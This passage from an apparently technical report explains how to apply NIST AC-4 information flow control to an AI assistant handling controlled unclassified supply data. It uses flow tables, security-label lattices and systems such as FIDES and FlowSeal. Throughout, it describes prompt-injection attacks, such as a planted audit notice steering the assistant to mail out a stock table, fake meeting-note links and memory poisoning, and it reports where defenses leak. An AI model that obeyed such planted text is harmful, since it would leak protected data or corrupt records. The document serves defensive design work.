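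An authorizing official can also cite NIST on the risk. In a January 2026 request for information on agent security, NIST (2026) stated that research by its staff had demonstrated agent hijacking. It listed least privilege and "zero trust" design among the defenses already in use. A zero-trust design does not trust a request just because it comes from inside the network, so it is hard to reconcile with a policy that relies on the network's edge. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarizes the more than 80 substantive comments NIST received and reports that several commenters want at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model. The comments are not binding, but they make it harder to argue that firewall rules are the accepted practice for agents.

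Firewall rules also leave a lot uncontrolled in this office. The assistant sends mail through the office's own server, so the firewall allows it as an approved connection from an approved machine, without checking the message's content or whose text prompted it. The firewall also allows updates to the supply records, which stay on internal routes. Web requests are another gap, since an assistant can put stock levels in a search query or web address.

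Some attacks need no protected data. In one test, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation planted instructions for an agent to email everyone the user had a meeting with. Each personalized message included a link, supposedly to meeting notes, that an attacker could control. NIST reports that the center could often get the agent to follow malicious instructions in this and two other new kinds of attack. In the logistics office, such messages would pass between colleagues and contain no CUI, so a rule about CUI in outgoing mail would also miss them.

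A firewall-only policy is easier to defend for an assistant that reads only public pages and has no tools. For the logistics office, it would formally satisfy AC-4 but leave the official to accept nearly all of the risk the assistant adds.

### What a model provider can supply

If the office uses a hosted model, as it probably does, it can inherit some controls from the provider. NIST calls a control "common" when one organization implements it and other systems rely on it, and "hybrid" when the provider implements part of it and the inheriting system implements the rest. A system that inherits a common control doesn't have to implement it again, but its owner and authorizing official must determine whether the protection is adequate for their risk.

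For a hosted model, AC-4 is best treated as a hybrid control. The provider can control traffic into and out of its servers and keep customers' prompts separate. A provider in FedRAMP's Class C or D must address both AC-4 and AC-4(21), the enhancement on separating flows. But FedRAMP lets the provider fill in the blanks in both, so two authorized providers may enforce different policies. NIST expects providers of common controls to share implementation details and assessment results, which the office should use to find out how its provider filled in the blanks.

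The provider can't supply the rules that depend on the office's own information. It receives a prompt but can't know that one paragraph is CUI, that another came from a stranger, or that a certain contractor may see delivery dates but not stock levels. The "send mail" and "update record" calls also run in the office's application, so the office has to enforce the rules on them. Some tools run on the provider's servers instead, as web search does in some hosted services. Their requests never pass through the office's gateway, so the office must either rely on the provider's flow rules or turn the tools off.

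The provider is also a destination, because each time the application runs the model, it sends the whole context, including any CUI file, to another organization. NIST notes that transfers between organizations may need an agreement that specifies how the parties enforce the flow, and refers to CA-3, the control on information exchange. The office's flow policy should list this transfer, which is easy to overlook because it happens at every step.

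### NIST's guidance for AI systems

NIST has a project that could eventually help agencies fill in the blank. It is writing overlays, which are sets of controls, enhancements and suggested parameter values for particular kinds of system. NIST started the project in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. On October 20, 2026 it changed the name to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, or COSIS, because an executive order of September 29 had told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The new name does not signal a narrower subject. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still lists five ordinary use cases:

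- generative systems such as assistants
- predictive systems
- single agents
- groups of agents
- controls for developers

The logistics assistant reads documents and calls tools, so it fits the generative and single-agent cases. NIST plans to cover generative AI in NISTIR 8605B and agents in NISTIR 8605D. It first aimed to issue a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. It later moved the target for the first two volumes to the April-to-June quarter of 2026 and planned to finish the series in 2027. By early December 2026, the project page still listed no public draft of any volume.

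The most detailed document so far, an annotated outline from January 2026 (NIST, 2026), covers only predictive AI. Its two scenarios involve a system that forecasts equipment failures and one that screens job applicants. NIST assumes that the organization has already implemented the moderate baseline, which includes AC-4. The outline's lists of proposed controls do not name AC-4, though NIST says the lists are incomplete.

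The assumption about the baseline does not fully explain the omission of AC-4, because the outline lists other controls from the moderate baseline, including AC-3 and AC-6. More likely, the lists are unfinished or flow control matters less for a system that mainly produces predictions. In either case, an agency should not conclude that NIST considers AC-4 irrelevant to assistants. The outline also includes related controls, such as SC-7(10) on preventing exfiltration, SI-10 on validating inputs, and SI-15 on filtering outputs.

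The format of the overlays may matter more than this first list, because each entry can recommend values for organization-defined parameters. For RA-5, the control on vulnerability scanning, the outline proposes scans at deployment and after significant changes to the model. NIST could use NISTIR 8605D to recommend a flow policy for agents in the same way, and authorizing officials could then compare an agency's own wording with it.

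NIST is also revising its catalog of attacks on AI systems. On November 9, 2026, it released the first public draft of SP 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Maia Hamin of NIST and four co-authors, which continues the earlier NIST AI 100-2 series. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems and their mitigations, with a new index of those attacks. The comment period closes on December 18. The draft is a taxonomy intended to give other standards a common vocabulary, so it requires nothing of agencies under AC-4. It could still influence the overlays, since NIST begins each one by matching the attacks in its taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53. The 2026 outline used the 2025 edition of the taxonomy, and an index of attacks on agents would be a natural starting point for NISTIR 8605D.

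### A flow table for the logistics office

Until then, the office has to write its own policy. The table below shows one way to do this. "Outside text" means any email or web page that someone outside the office wrote.

| Source | Destination | Condition | Action on violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUI supply file | The assistant's context | The officer may read the file, and the request concerns it | Leave the file out and tell the officer |
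| Everything in the context | The model provider's servers | The provider has an authorization and an agreement that cover CUI | Do not run the model |
| CUI supply file | Mail to an outside address | An official who may release the file has approved the text and the recipient | Block the message and alert security staff |
| CUI supply file | A web address or search query | The officer or the application's fixed settings supplied the whole address or query | Refuse the request and alert security staff |
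| Outside text | Any message the assistant sends, including to colleagues | The officer has named the recipient and approved the text and any links | Keep the message as a draft |
| Outside text | A supply record | The change affects only the delivery date in that supplier's record, and the officer has confirmed it | Leave the record as it is and show the officer the proposed change |
| Outside text | Notes that the assistant keeps for later requests | None; the office never allows this flow | Discard the note and record the attempt |

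Two general rules complete the policy. First, the application refuses any flow into or out of the assistant unless the table or another approved rule allows it. Second, output counts as coming from a source if the model produced it while text from that source was in the context. The second rule adopts the influence reading. Without it, the third row would cover a copied stock table but might not cover a paraphrase or a "yes".

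In the attack on the office, the outgoing message violates the third row, because no official approved the release, and the fifth, because the officer did not name the recipient. When two rows apply, the message must satisfy both. The fifth row would also stop the fake meeting notes from NIST's test. Under the sixth row, the officer would see a false delivery date from an email before it entered the record, although a careless officer could still confirm it.

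The fourth row closes the web-request gap that the firewall leaves open. After the application has loaded the CUI file, it can still fetch the shipping schedule from a fixed address, but the model cannot compose a web address, because the address could contain part of the file. The last row covers attacks like the one on ChatGPT's memory.

These rules will sometimes block harmless work. Once the supply file is in the context, the assistant can't even send the supplier a thank-you note without approval from someone authorized to release CUI. The office could make an exception for a fixed acknowledgement, but only if the application sends it to every supplier regardless of stock levels, because otherwise a missing acknowledgement would reveal something about the file.

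AC-4 calls for "approved authorizations", so people with the right authority need to approve the table. The assistant's developers shouldn't decide on their own who may receive CUI. The owner of the supply files should approve the first four rows, and the owner of the records system should approve the sixth. The application can check the "source" column only if it tracks where text came from, usually with labels. Each row should also be concrete enough for an assessor to test, so the conditions refer to named people, fields and tools and avoid terms such as "suspicious content".

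### Withdrawing the mail tool with AC-4(3)

The fifth row requires the officer to approve each message that outside text may have influenced. A stricter alternative is to disable "send mail" as soon as outside text enters the context. AC-4(3), the enhancement on dynamic information flow control, is the most natural place for such a rule. In the logistics office it could work as follows:

1. The officer makes a request. The context contains no outside text, and "send mail" is available, subject to the table.
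2. The application retrieves the supplier's email. Before it adds the email to the context, it sets a marker in its own memory, outside the model, to show that outside text is present.
3. The model produces a call to "send mail". The code that runs tools checks the marker and refuses the call.
4. The assistant shows the message to the officer as a draft. The officer can send it from an ordinary mail program if the table allows the release.
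5. The marker stays set until the application starts a new context that contains none of the old text.

The code that runs the tool has to refuse the call. If the application only removed "send mail" from the tool descriptions, the model could still produce a call it had seen earlier in the conversation. Summarizing the context does not justify clearing the marker, because the summary may repeat or reflect the planted instructions.

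The advantage of this rule is that the application has to check only one fact about the context, not whether the supplier's email influenced a particular message or whether a phrase came from the CUI file. The rule in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* is less restrictive, blocking mail only when both outside text and sensitive data are present. It would let the assistant answer a supplier's general question when no CUI file is loaded. But it would also let planted text cause the assistant to send false meeting notes to colleagues, since that attack needs no sensitive data. For an office that handles CUI every day, the stricter rule is probably worth the inconvenience.

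NIST's text allows this use of AC-4(3), though NIST seems to have had something else in mind. The control statement, worded almost the same as the base control, requires only that the system enforce the flow policies the organization defines. The idea of dynamic rules comes from the title and the discussion, which describes "allowing or disallowing information flows based on changing conditions". NIST's examples are changes in risk tolerance as a mission becomes more urgent, changes in the threat environment, and the detection of harmful events. An ordinary supplier's email is not a harmful event, and the other examples suggest changes that affect a whole organization over hours or days rather than one conversation over seconds.

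However, NIST introduces these conditions with "include", so the list is not exhaustive. Outside text in the context also changes the threat to that conversation, because someone without authority can try to steer the assistant. The comparison is reasonable, and the discussion doesn't limit how quickly or how locally a condition may change. The discussion also supports a rule that loosens restrictions. For example, during an urgent resupply, an authorized official could restore "send mail" for a limited time and accept the added risk.

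The office could put the same rule in its base AC-4 policy without selecting AC-4(3), since the base control doesn't require a policy to stay the same throughout a conversation. The practical benefit of selecting the enhancement is that the rule becomes a separate requirement with its own entry in the security plan. Withdrawing "send mail" protects only against leaks and false messages. The "update record" tool remains available, so the office still needs the officer's confirmation to protect the delivery date.

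## Security attributes and how they combine when text is mixed

The marker that withdraws "send mail" is a simple security label with two possible values for the whole context. The office's flow table requires more detail because its rows distinguish CUI from public information, and outside text from the office's own. The application therefore has to label each piece of text as it arrives, and it needs a rule for labeling what the model writes after reading several pieces.

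### What NIST requires of a label

NIST calls labels "security attributes". AC-4(1), the enhancement on object attributes, requires a system to base flow decisions on the attributes of the information, its source and its destination. For example, information labeled Secret may go to a destination labeled Secret, but Top Secret information may not. The network addresses in a firewall rule can also count as attributes, so an agency could satisfy AC-4(1) with the firewalls it already has. If the office wants AC-4(1) to cover the assistant's context, it should fill in the enhancement's blanks with attributes such as "CUI" and "outside text".

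AC-4(6) requires flow control based on metadata, or information about other information. NIST advises organizations to consider whether the metadata is accurate, whether someone could change it without authority, and how firmly it stays attached to its data. In the logistics office, if a clerk saves a CUI table in a public folder, the application may label it public. If the application copies labels from the header of an incoming email, a hostile sender can write "trusted" there.

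Keeping security attributes attached to text is a particular problem for retrieved documents. NIST distinguishes a marking, which people read, from a label, which is part of the system's internal data structures. A "CUI" banner at the top of a file is a marking. When a retriever cuts the file into passages, a passage from page three no longer includes the banner, so the application has to copy the file's label to every passage in the index.

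AC-16, "Security and Privacy Attributes", is the general control on labels. It requires an organization to provide the means to attach attributes to information in storage, in process or in transmission, to keep them attached, and to audit changes to them. The text in a context window is information in process, so AC-16 fits it more easily than AC-4 does. AC-16(1) adds that the system must assign attributes "as information is created and combined", and a model does both each time it answers from several documents. According to CSF Tools' *AC-16* page, the control is in none of NIST's low, moderate or high baselines, so the office would have to select it.

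AC-16(8) lets the organization choose how to bind a label to its data. NIST's example, a digital signature, can protect the label on a stored file but not the label on a model's answer, because the answer is new text. Inside the assistant, the application has to keep its own list of messages and their labels where the model can't change it. Source marks in the text for the model to read are not a substitute, because the model can ignore them.

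### Which part of the context has the label

NIST attaches attributes to "objects", such as records, buffers, tables and files. A context window could count as one object, like a buffer, or as many objects.

A single label for the whole window is the easiest to maintain. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) does this in ELBA, a system where reading a source raises the label of the whole computation. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for AI agents, uses one label for everything a shell command reads. The label also covers any file the command opened but never read, so it may reflect information that had no effect on the output.

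Labels on separate messages are more precise and nearly as easy, because the application already stores the context as a list of messages with roles. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labeling by message as a practical choice, or by website of origin for an agent that browses the web. An application can also label the fields within a message. For example, the mail server may be able to authenticate the sender's address in an email, but the sender controls the body. AC-4(13) supports this approach by requiring the system to split information into policy-relevant components when transferring it between security domains.

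Below that level, labeling becomes guesswork because the boundaries between tokens don't show which tokens should share a label. If the assistant writes "500 generators", the number may come from the supply file, the supplier's email, or both.

Precise labels also stop being useful once the model reads the text, because its answer may depend on anything in the context window. The office should therefore label fields and messages as they arrive, and give whatever the model produces the combined label of everything in the window.

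### The lattice and the join

Each label in the office has two parts. The confidentiality part is "public" or "CUI", and the integrity part is "trusted" or "untrusted". The symbol ⊑ means "is no more restrictive than":

public ⊑ CUI and trusted ⊑ untrusted

"Untrusted" is the higher value because the system must restrict what untrusted text can influence. A complete label is a pair (c, i), and the application compares pairs one part at a time:

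(c₁, i₁) ⊑ (c₂, i₂) exactly when c₁ ⊑ c₂ and i₁ ⊑ i₂

The four labels form a small lattice of the kind Denning described. The least restrictive label is (public, trusted) and the most restrictive is (CUI, untrusted). The other two, (CUI, trusted) and (public, untrusted), can't be ranked against each other, because each is more restrictive than the other in one respect.

The join, written ⊔, gives the label of mixed information. It takes the more restrictive value of each part. The supply file is (CUI, trusted) and the supplier's email is (public, untrusted), so a context with both has this label:

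(CUI, trusted) ⊔ (public, untrusted) = (CUI, untrusted)

Now give each tool a ceiling, which is the most restrictive context label under which it may run. For mail to outside addresses the ceiling is (public, untrusted), since the message must not contain CUI. For record updates it is (CUI, trusted), since the records may hold CUI but outsiders must not influence them. (The office's flow table is stricter about mail, because it also requires the officer to approve messages that outside text may have influenced.)

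With only the supply file in the context, the assistant may update records but not write to outsiders. With only the email, the reverse is true. With both, the label exceeds both ceilings, so the assistant can do neither. This stops the false delivery date and the theft of the stock table, but it also stops the correction that the officer asked for.

The office may need more than two levels of confidentiality, since some contractors are allowed to see some CUI. A label can instead be the set of people who may read the information, and the join is then the overlap between the sets. If officers and carrier A may read one file, and officers and carrier B may read another, only the officers may read an answer based on both. If two files have no readers in common, nobody may read an answer based on both.

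The join can also be too permissive. In its discussion of AC-16(1), NIST notes that combined information can have different characteristics from its elements. Fifty public delivery dates may together reveal where a unit is preparing to deploy, but the join of fifty public labels is still public. The office would need a separate rule for such cases, such as treating any list of more than ten deliveries as CUI.

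### Label creep in a ten-step session

A join produces a label at least as restrictive as each label it combines, so the context's label can only rise or stay the same during a long session. The table shows ten additions to one context, using the two ceilings above.

| Step | Added to the context | Context label | Outside mail | Record updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A question about the office's opening hours | (public, trusted) | Open | Open |
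| 2 | The office's public contact list | (public, trusted) | Open | Open |
| 3 | A carrier's web page | (public, untrusted) | Open | Closed |
| 4 | A request to fix a misspelled name in a record | (public, untrusted) | Open | Closed |
| 5 | The CUI supply file | (CUI, untrusted) | Closed | Closed |
| 6 | A question about stock levels, with the answer | (CUI, untrusted) | Closed | Closed |
| 7 | A request to send the carrier a thank-you note | (CUI, untrusted) | Closed | Closed |
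| 8 | A summary that replaces steps 1 to 6 | (CUI, untrusted) | Closed | Closed |
| 9 | The public contact list again | (CUI, untrusted) | Closed | Closed |
| 10 | A request to mail the opening hours to a contractor | (CUI, untrusted) | Closed | Closed |

Only the web page and the supply file raised the label, but the assistant had to refuse three harmless requests, at steps 4, 7 and 10. The summary at step 8 didn't lower the label, because it has the joined label of everything it condenses.

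This effect, called label creep, worsens as sessions get longer. If each step independently has a 10% chance of adding CUI, the chance that the context is still public after n steps is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 35% after ten steps and 12% after twenty.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in groups of agents that share a task. Each task had up to 20 tool calls, some of which introduced sensitive information, and an agent's label rose whenever it received or passed on sensitive text. The researchers measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive information or ran under a sensitive label. They found three ways to reduce it: direct links between agents, so that fewer agents relay sensitive text; more agents, each with its own context; and dedicated agents for the sensitive tools. However,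 the number of links to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents.

None of these arrangements removed the problem, even when every agent could pass its results directly to the agent that needed them. This is partly because Gregory and colleagues gave their simulation no way to lower a label. The simulation also used no language model, and it counted calls with a sensitive label rather than those a real policy would block. It is therefore better evidence about how to arrange agents than about how much work an office would lose.

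### How FIDES keeps the label down

An assistant can avoid some label creep by not reading text that would raise its label. FIDES works this way. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed it at Microsoft. Its planner is the part of the program that decides whether to run the model, call a tool or finish. The planner keeps the conversation and a label for it, which is the join of the labels of all messages the model has seen. A tool call goes through these steps:

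1. A tool returns a result with a label, or with a separate label for each field. The system prompt and the user's request normally count as public and trusted.
2. The planner compares the result's label with the conversation's label. If the result would raise it, the planner stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model proposes the next call. It can use the variable's name as an argument, and the planner then substitutes the stored text, which the model has not read.
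4. Ordinary code checks the call against the policy. It looks at the label of the context in which the model chose the call and, separately, at the label of each argument.
5. If the call passes, the tool runs. The new result takes the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read. If the call fails, the tool doesn't run.

The policy can combine two rules. The first permits a consequential action only if trusted information led to it. The second permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read the data in it. The second rule keeps an injected instruction from sending data to anyone who lacks permission to read it, which limits the harm from prompt injection but doesn't prevent it.

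When the model needs to know what a variable contains, it can open the variable, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label. It can instead query a second, isolated model that has no tools, and limit the form of the answer. FIDES includes the type of the answer in the answer's label and orders types by how much information they can hold, from a yes/no value through a choice from a fixed list to free text. A policy can therefore accept untrusted yes/no values but reject untrusted free text.

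In the logistics office, FIDES would handle the officer's request roughly as follows. The planner stores the supply file and the supplier's email in variables, because each would raise the label of a public and trusted conversation. The model queries the isolated model on whether the delivery dates differ. The answer, "yes", is labeled (CUI, untrusted) and has the type yes/no, and the policy permits its use as a basis for the next step. The model then requests the date in the email, receives it as another variable, and proposes a call to "update record" with that variable as the new date.

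The main model never reads the audit notice, so it can't follow an instruction in the notice to send the stock table. The notice could still make the isolated model return a wrong answer or a wrong date. If the policy requires every argument to be trusted, the planner blocks the update. If the policy requires only that the decision to update be trusted, a false date can enter the record. To prevent this, the office's flow table requires the officer to confirm the date.

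In FIDES, designed by Costa and colleagues, ordinary code checks the policy before each call, and the language model does not decide the result, although *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes FIDES as leaving policy enforcement to the model.

### FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates four settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. It contained 97 user tasks, such as making a reservation or a payment, and 36 attacker goals. Each test placed malicious instructions in data the agent would read, then checked whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

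In tests with GPT-4o, an ordinary agent carried out 152 of the injected attacks. FIDES with its policy checks turned off carried out 21, because the model sometimes opened a variable and followed the instructions inside. With the checks on, FIDES carried out none. An ordinary agent with the same label checks also carried out none, so the checks, rather than the variables, explain why no attacks succeeded.

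The variables matter for usefulness. The table gives the percentage of user tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

On average, FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with label checks, but far fewer than the agent without checks. Travel tasks were an exception to the advantage over the agent with checks, because many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context and GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. Some failures were intentional, since several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

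The score of zero depends on two choices that favored FIDES. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks, but the researchers inspected them and excluded cases in which the policy had blocked the action, the policy permitted it, or the attack only altered some text. The researchers also labeled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. An office doesn't know in advance where an attacker will write, so its labels will be less accurate.

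Newer models have made AgentDojo's attacks a weak test. In the experiments in *Language-Based Agent Control*, every model resisted all 105 attacks even without policy enforcement. A perfect security score on these attacks is therefore weak evidence that a label system works, and the number of tasks an agent can complete under that system is more informative. Label checks still reduce that number substantially. *SPA*, which keeps labels on stored results so that an untrusted invoice from Monday is still untrusted on Tuesday, completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks without label checks and 29.0% with them.

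Better planning recovers some of this loss. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prudentia, a successor to FIDES that gives the model the labels and policies that apply, so it can avoid opening a variable that would block a later step. With GPT-5 and no human approvals, FIDES completed 57.1% of tasks and Prudentia 72.7%. Both systems applied equally strict checks, so much of the loss in earlier tests came from not giving models this information.

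### Labels finer than the join

FIDES avoids raising the label, but once the model has read a text, the full join applies. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes three lines of research that could lead to more precise labels:

- **Graded labels** would record how much information an output contains about each source, instead of only whether the source was present.
- **Causal labels** would come from experiments in which the system removes or changes a source and measures the effect on the agent's actions.
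- **Mechanistic labels** would come from a simplified account of the model's internal computation, through which the system could track information as it does in an ordinary program.

Early versions of the first two exist. Štorek and colleagues' measure of influence in bits is a graded label, and the replacement test by Cai and colleagues is a causal one. The replacement test found 93.5% of the real flows in its benchmark. In most of the flows it missed, the text had changed form or passed from one session to another, and an attacker could aim for these cases.

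No one can yet show which tokens influenced an output, or that a given token did not. Replacing the supplier's email with neutral text tests only one replacement in one context, and the next email will be different. If an estimate wrongly shows that the supply file had no influence, the system removes the CUI label from a message that needs it. A join may be too strict, but it keeps the label. For CUI, the office should therefore use influence estimates to raise alarms or help a reviewer, not to lower a label.

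Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and co-workers that avoids part of the problem. It estimates which messages influenced an answer, discards the answer, and runs the model again with only those messages. The new answer can take a less restrictive label because the model produced it without reading the other messages. However, the choice of messages depended on all of them, so a small implicit flow remains.

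### Declassification and endorsement

Joins never lower a label, so an assistant that must mix sources also needs the "trustworthy regrading mechanisms" that NIST mentions in its discussion of AC-4. One kind of regrading, declassification, lowers sensitivity, as when an official approves a delivery date from the supply file for release to the supplier. The other kind, endorsement, raises trust, as when the officer confirms that a date in the supplier's email may go into the record.

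AC-16(9) and AC-3(3) restrict label changes more strictly than AC-16(2), which lets authorized individuals or "processes acting on behalf of individuals" change labels. The wording of AC-16(2) could seem to let the model regrade text, since the assistant acts on the officer's behalf. AC-16(9) permits changes only through regrading mechanisms that the organization has validated, and NIST expects these to have a single purpose and limited functions, unlike a general-purpose model with mail and record tools. AC-3(3) prevents ordinary users and processes from changing labels or choosing the labels of new information, unless the policy gives them that privilege.

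Security is another reason to keep this power from any model that has read untrusted text. An attacker could write in the audit notice that headquarters has cleared the stock table for release. If the model could remove the CUI label, the attacker could defeat the label's protection just by persuading the model to remove it. Regrading requires trusted inputs, so when the email is in the context, the check that blocks a record update should also block a label change.

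*SafeFlow* (2026), a system for groups of agents, keeps a label in place until the flow satisfies an explicit release rule. A model may cite passages as evidence, but its explanations can't remove a label.

### A separate model as declassifier

A second model that has not taken part in the conversation is a more plausible regrading mechanism. FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, uses one for declassification. It has three levels of confidentiality: external destinations at the bottom, the agent's working memory in the middle, and sensitive records at the top. Text that the agent derives from several records takes the join of their labels. Code outside the model intercepts each outgoing message and permits it on one of two conditions:

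label of the content ⊑ label of the destination, or declassify(content, destination) = SAFE

The "declassify" function is FlowSeal's checker, which compares the message with the sensitive records. It is a separate model that is not given the conversation and outputs only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". The researchers proved that FlowSeal sends content derived from a sensitive record to an unauthorized destination only if this model wrongly outputs "SAFE", so confidentiality depends entirely on the model's accuracy.

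That model was fairly accurate in their tests. Across eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3% of the sensitive items. In one attack, an outsider invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, so the disclosure looks like ordinary teamwork. An agent protected only by a detailed prompt leaked 52.2% of the items, compared with 0.5% for FlowSeal. FlowSeal also completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the best alternative's 75.9%.

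In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the declassifier with a fixed rule. When the rule always answered "BLOCKED", the agent completed none of the harmless tasks, partly because every recipient in the test was unknown and the owners of the data ignored requests for permission. With a rule that always answered "SAFE", the agent completed 79.4% of the harmless tasks but leaked 24.9% of the items in the shared-document attack. Despite the test setup, the first result shows how label creep can make strict tracking useless when nothing can lower a label.

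FlowSeal's declassifier has a single purpose and limited functions, as NIST recommends for regrading mechanisms. Isolation doesn't fully protect it, because the message it inspects comes from a model that may have read an attacker's text. The office could reasonably let it clear thank-you notes and similar messages that should contain no CUI. A leak rate of up to 3.3% is too high for the declassifier to be the only safeguard for stock levels, and an official should still approve any message that deliberately includes CUI. FlowSeal doesn't protect integrity and leaves prompt injection to other defenses, so it would not stop a false delivery date.

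### Endorsing a date instead of an email

Prudentia leaves endorsement to a person. When the model needs to read an untrusted email, it can ask the user to endorse it first. If the user agrees, the email counts as trusted and the conversation's label doesn't rise. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, endorsing an email with ten tasks once replaces ten separate approvals. This matters because people who see too many prompts start to approve them without reading. With GPT-5, Prudentia needed about 7 human decisions across all the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with about 41 for FIDES.

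But endorsing a whole email is risky in the logistics office. The officer might check the delivery dates at the top and approve the message without noticing the audit notice below them. The notice would then count as trusted, and the model could act on it without another integrity check. Verifying the sender wouldn't prevent this, because an attacker who has taken over a supplier's account can pass the verification. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that authentication shows where a text came from, not that it is safe or correct.

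Kolluri and colleagues deliberately gave Prudentia no equivalent of declassification. Whether private information may be released depends on the situation, so they prefer having a person approve each message to removing the label from the data. Under the office's flow table, an official likewise approves a particular text for a particular recipient.

Endorsement should be equally narrow. The application can show the officer the supplier's name, the old date and the proposed date, and endorse only the proposed date for that record. The rest of the email stays untrusted, and so does any context that includes it. If the office has selected AC-16, it must also audit the change, so the log should show the endorsed date, its old and new labels, and the officer who approved it.

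## Marking where text came from

To endorse a delivery date without endorsing the rest of an email, the application must record which text came from the email, in a form ordinary code can read. Many developers also mark the source in the prompt for the model, and people call both practices source labeling. The mark in the prompt makes the model more likely to treat a passage as data, while a policy enforcement point uses the application's record to determine whether a tool call runs.

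### A message that claims to come from inside

One example in AC-4 is blocking outside traffic that claims to come from within the organization. The sender writes the source address in a packet's header, so the address can be false. But the firewall can detect which network connection delivered the packet, and the sender can't change that. If a packet with an internal address arrives on the outside connection, the firewall drops it, whatever else it contains.

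An email can make the same false claim in words. Suppose the audit notice says it comes from the office's administrators and copies the style of the system prompt. The application fetched the text with its mail reader, so it has the information needed to identify the text as email. If it supplies that information only as a mark in the prompt, the passage's style can still lead the model to disregard the mark. The style has no effect if ordinary code checks the text's source before a tool runs.

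AC-4(17), the enhancement on domain authentication, requires a system to "uniquely identify and authenticate source and destination points" for a transfer. The agency chooses whether to identify them by organization, system, application, service or individual. The requirement applies even when a transfer stays within one security domain, but neither NIST's nor CNSS's baselines include it, so the office would have to select it.

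The office could identify the officer by login, the supply file by the records system that holds it, the email by the sending organization, and the web page by the site's certificate. It would also have to identify the destination of each outgoing message, which it could not do for the unknown address in the audit notice. NIST explains that attribution lets investigators reconstruct events and trace violations to organizations or people. It lists IA-9, on authenticating services, as a related control. According to Open Security Architecture's *IA-09 Service Identification and Authentication*, IA-9 methods include electronic signatures and "provenance graphs", which are records of what came from where.

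The usual role marks in a prompt are too coarse for AC-4(17), even if the model follows them perfectly. NIST expects labels to distinguish the systems, organizations and individuals that prepare, send or receive information, but the CUI supply file and the stranger's email both reach the model with the same role, as tool results.

### Marks for the model to read

Role tokens are the most basic of these marks. The application puts special tokens around each message and names its role, such as "user" or "tool". Only the application can insert these tokens. If an email contains the same characters, the software converts them to ordinary text. The model therefore always has reliable evidence of a passage's role. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a two-layer network could use this evidence correctly.

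Large models learn to identify a passage's role from cues less reliable than its tags, such as style, because style nearly always matches role in the training data. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured this with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state. They trained the probes on identical text with different role tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then gave four open models real user messages with tool tags. The probes gave these messages an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, whereas they would have rated them as tool output if the models had relied on the tags.

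This confusion also predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly.

Developers have added stronger marks in roughly this order:

- **Delimiters and spotlighting.** A delimiter is a tag or symbol that shows where a piece of data begins and ends. Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, combines such marks with an explanation in the prompt.
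- **Training on structured queries.** StruQ puts instructions and data in separate parts of the prompt and trains the model to ignore commands in the data part. SecAlign shows the model pairs of answers during training and rewards it for preferring the answer that ignores the planted command.
- **Instruction hierarchies.** The developer ranks the roles and trains the model to follow the higher-ranked role when instructions conflict.
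- **Separate embeddings.** ASIDE changes the numbers that represent a token, depending on whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give a precise version of OpenAI's hierarchy, which ranks the roles as system, developer, user and tool. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the instructions of role i permit. Starting from the highest role, the permitted set changes as follows:

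Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't

A lower role can therefore narrow the choice but can't override a higher one. Taken literally, this rule would not stop the audit notice, because the officer asked for a correction and did not forbid sending mail, so the assistant could obey both the officer and the notice. Guo and colleagues train their model to ignore commands planted in tool results, but an office that relies on a hierarchy should still state in its system prompt that retrieved text may never cause the assistant to send a message.

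ASIDE works at an earlier stage. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes ASIDE as applying an orthogonal rotation to the embeddings of data tokens. If e(t) is the usual embedding of token t, the model receives:

e(t) if t is part of an instruction, and R e(t) if t is part of the data, where RᵀR = I

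The rotation R preserves lengths and distances, so the words in an email keep their relations to one another. But each word is represented by different numbers than the same word in the system prompt. The sender can't choose the unrotated version, because the application decides which text is data.

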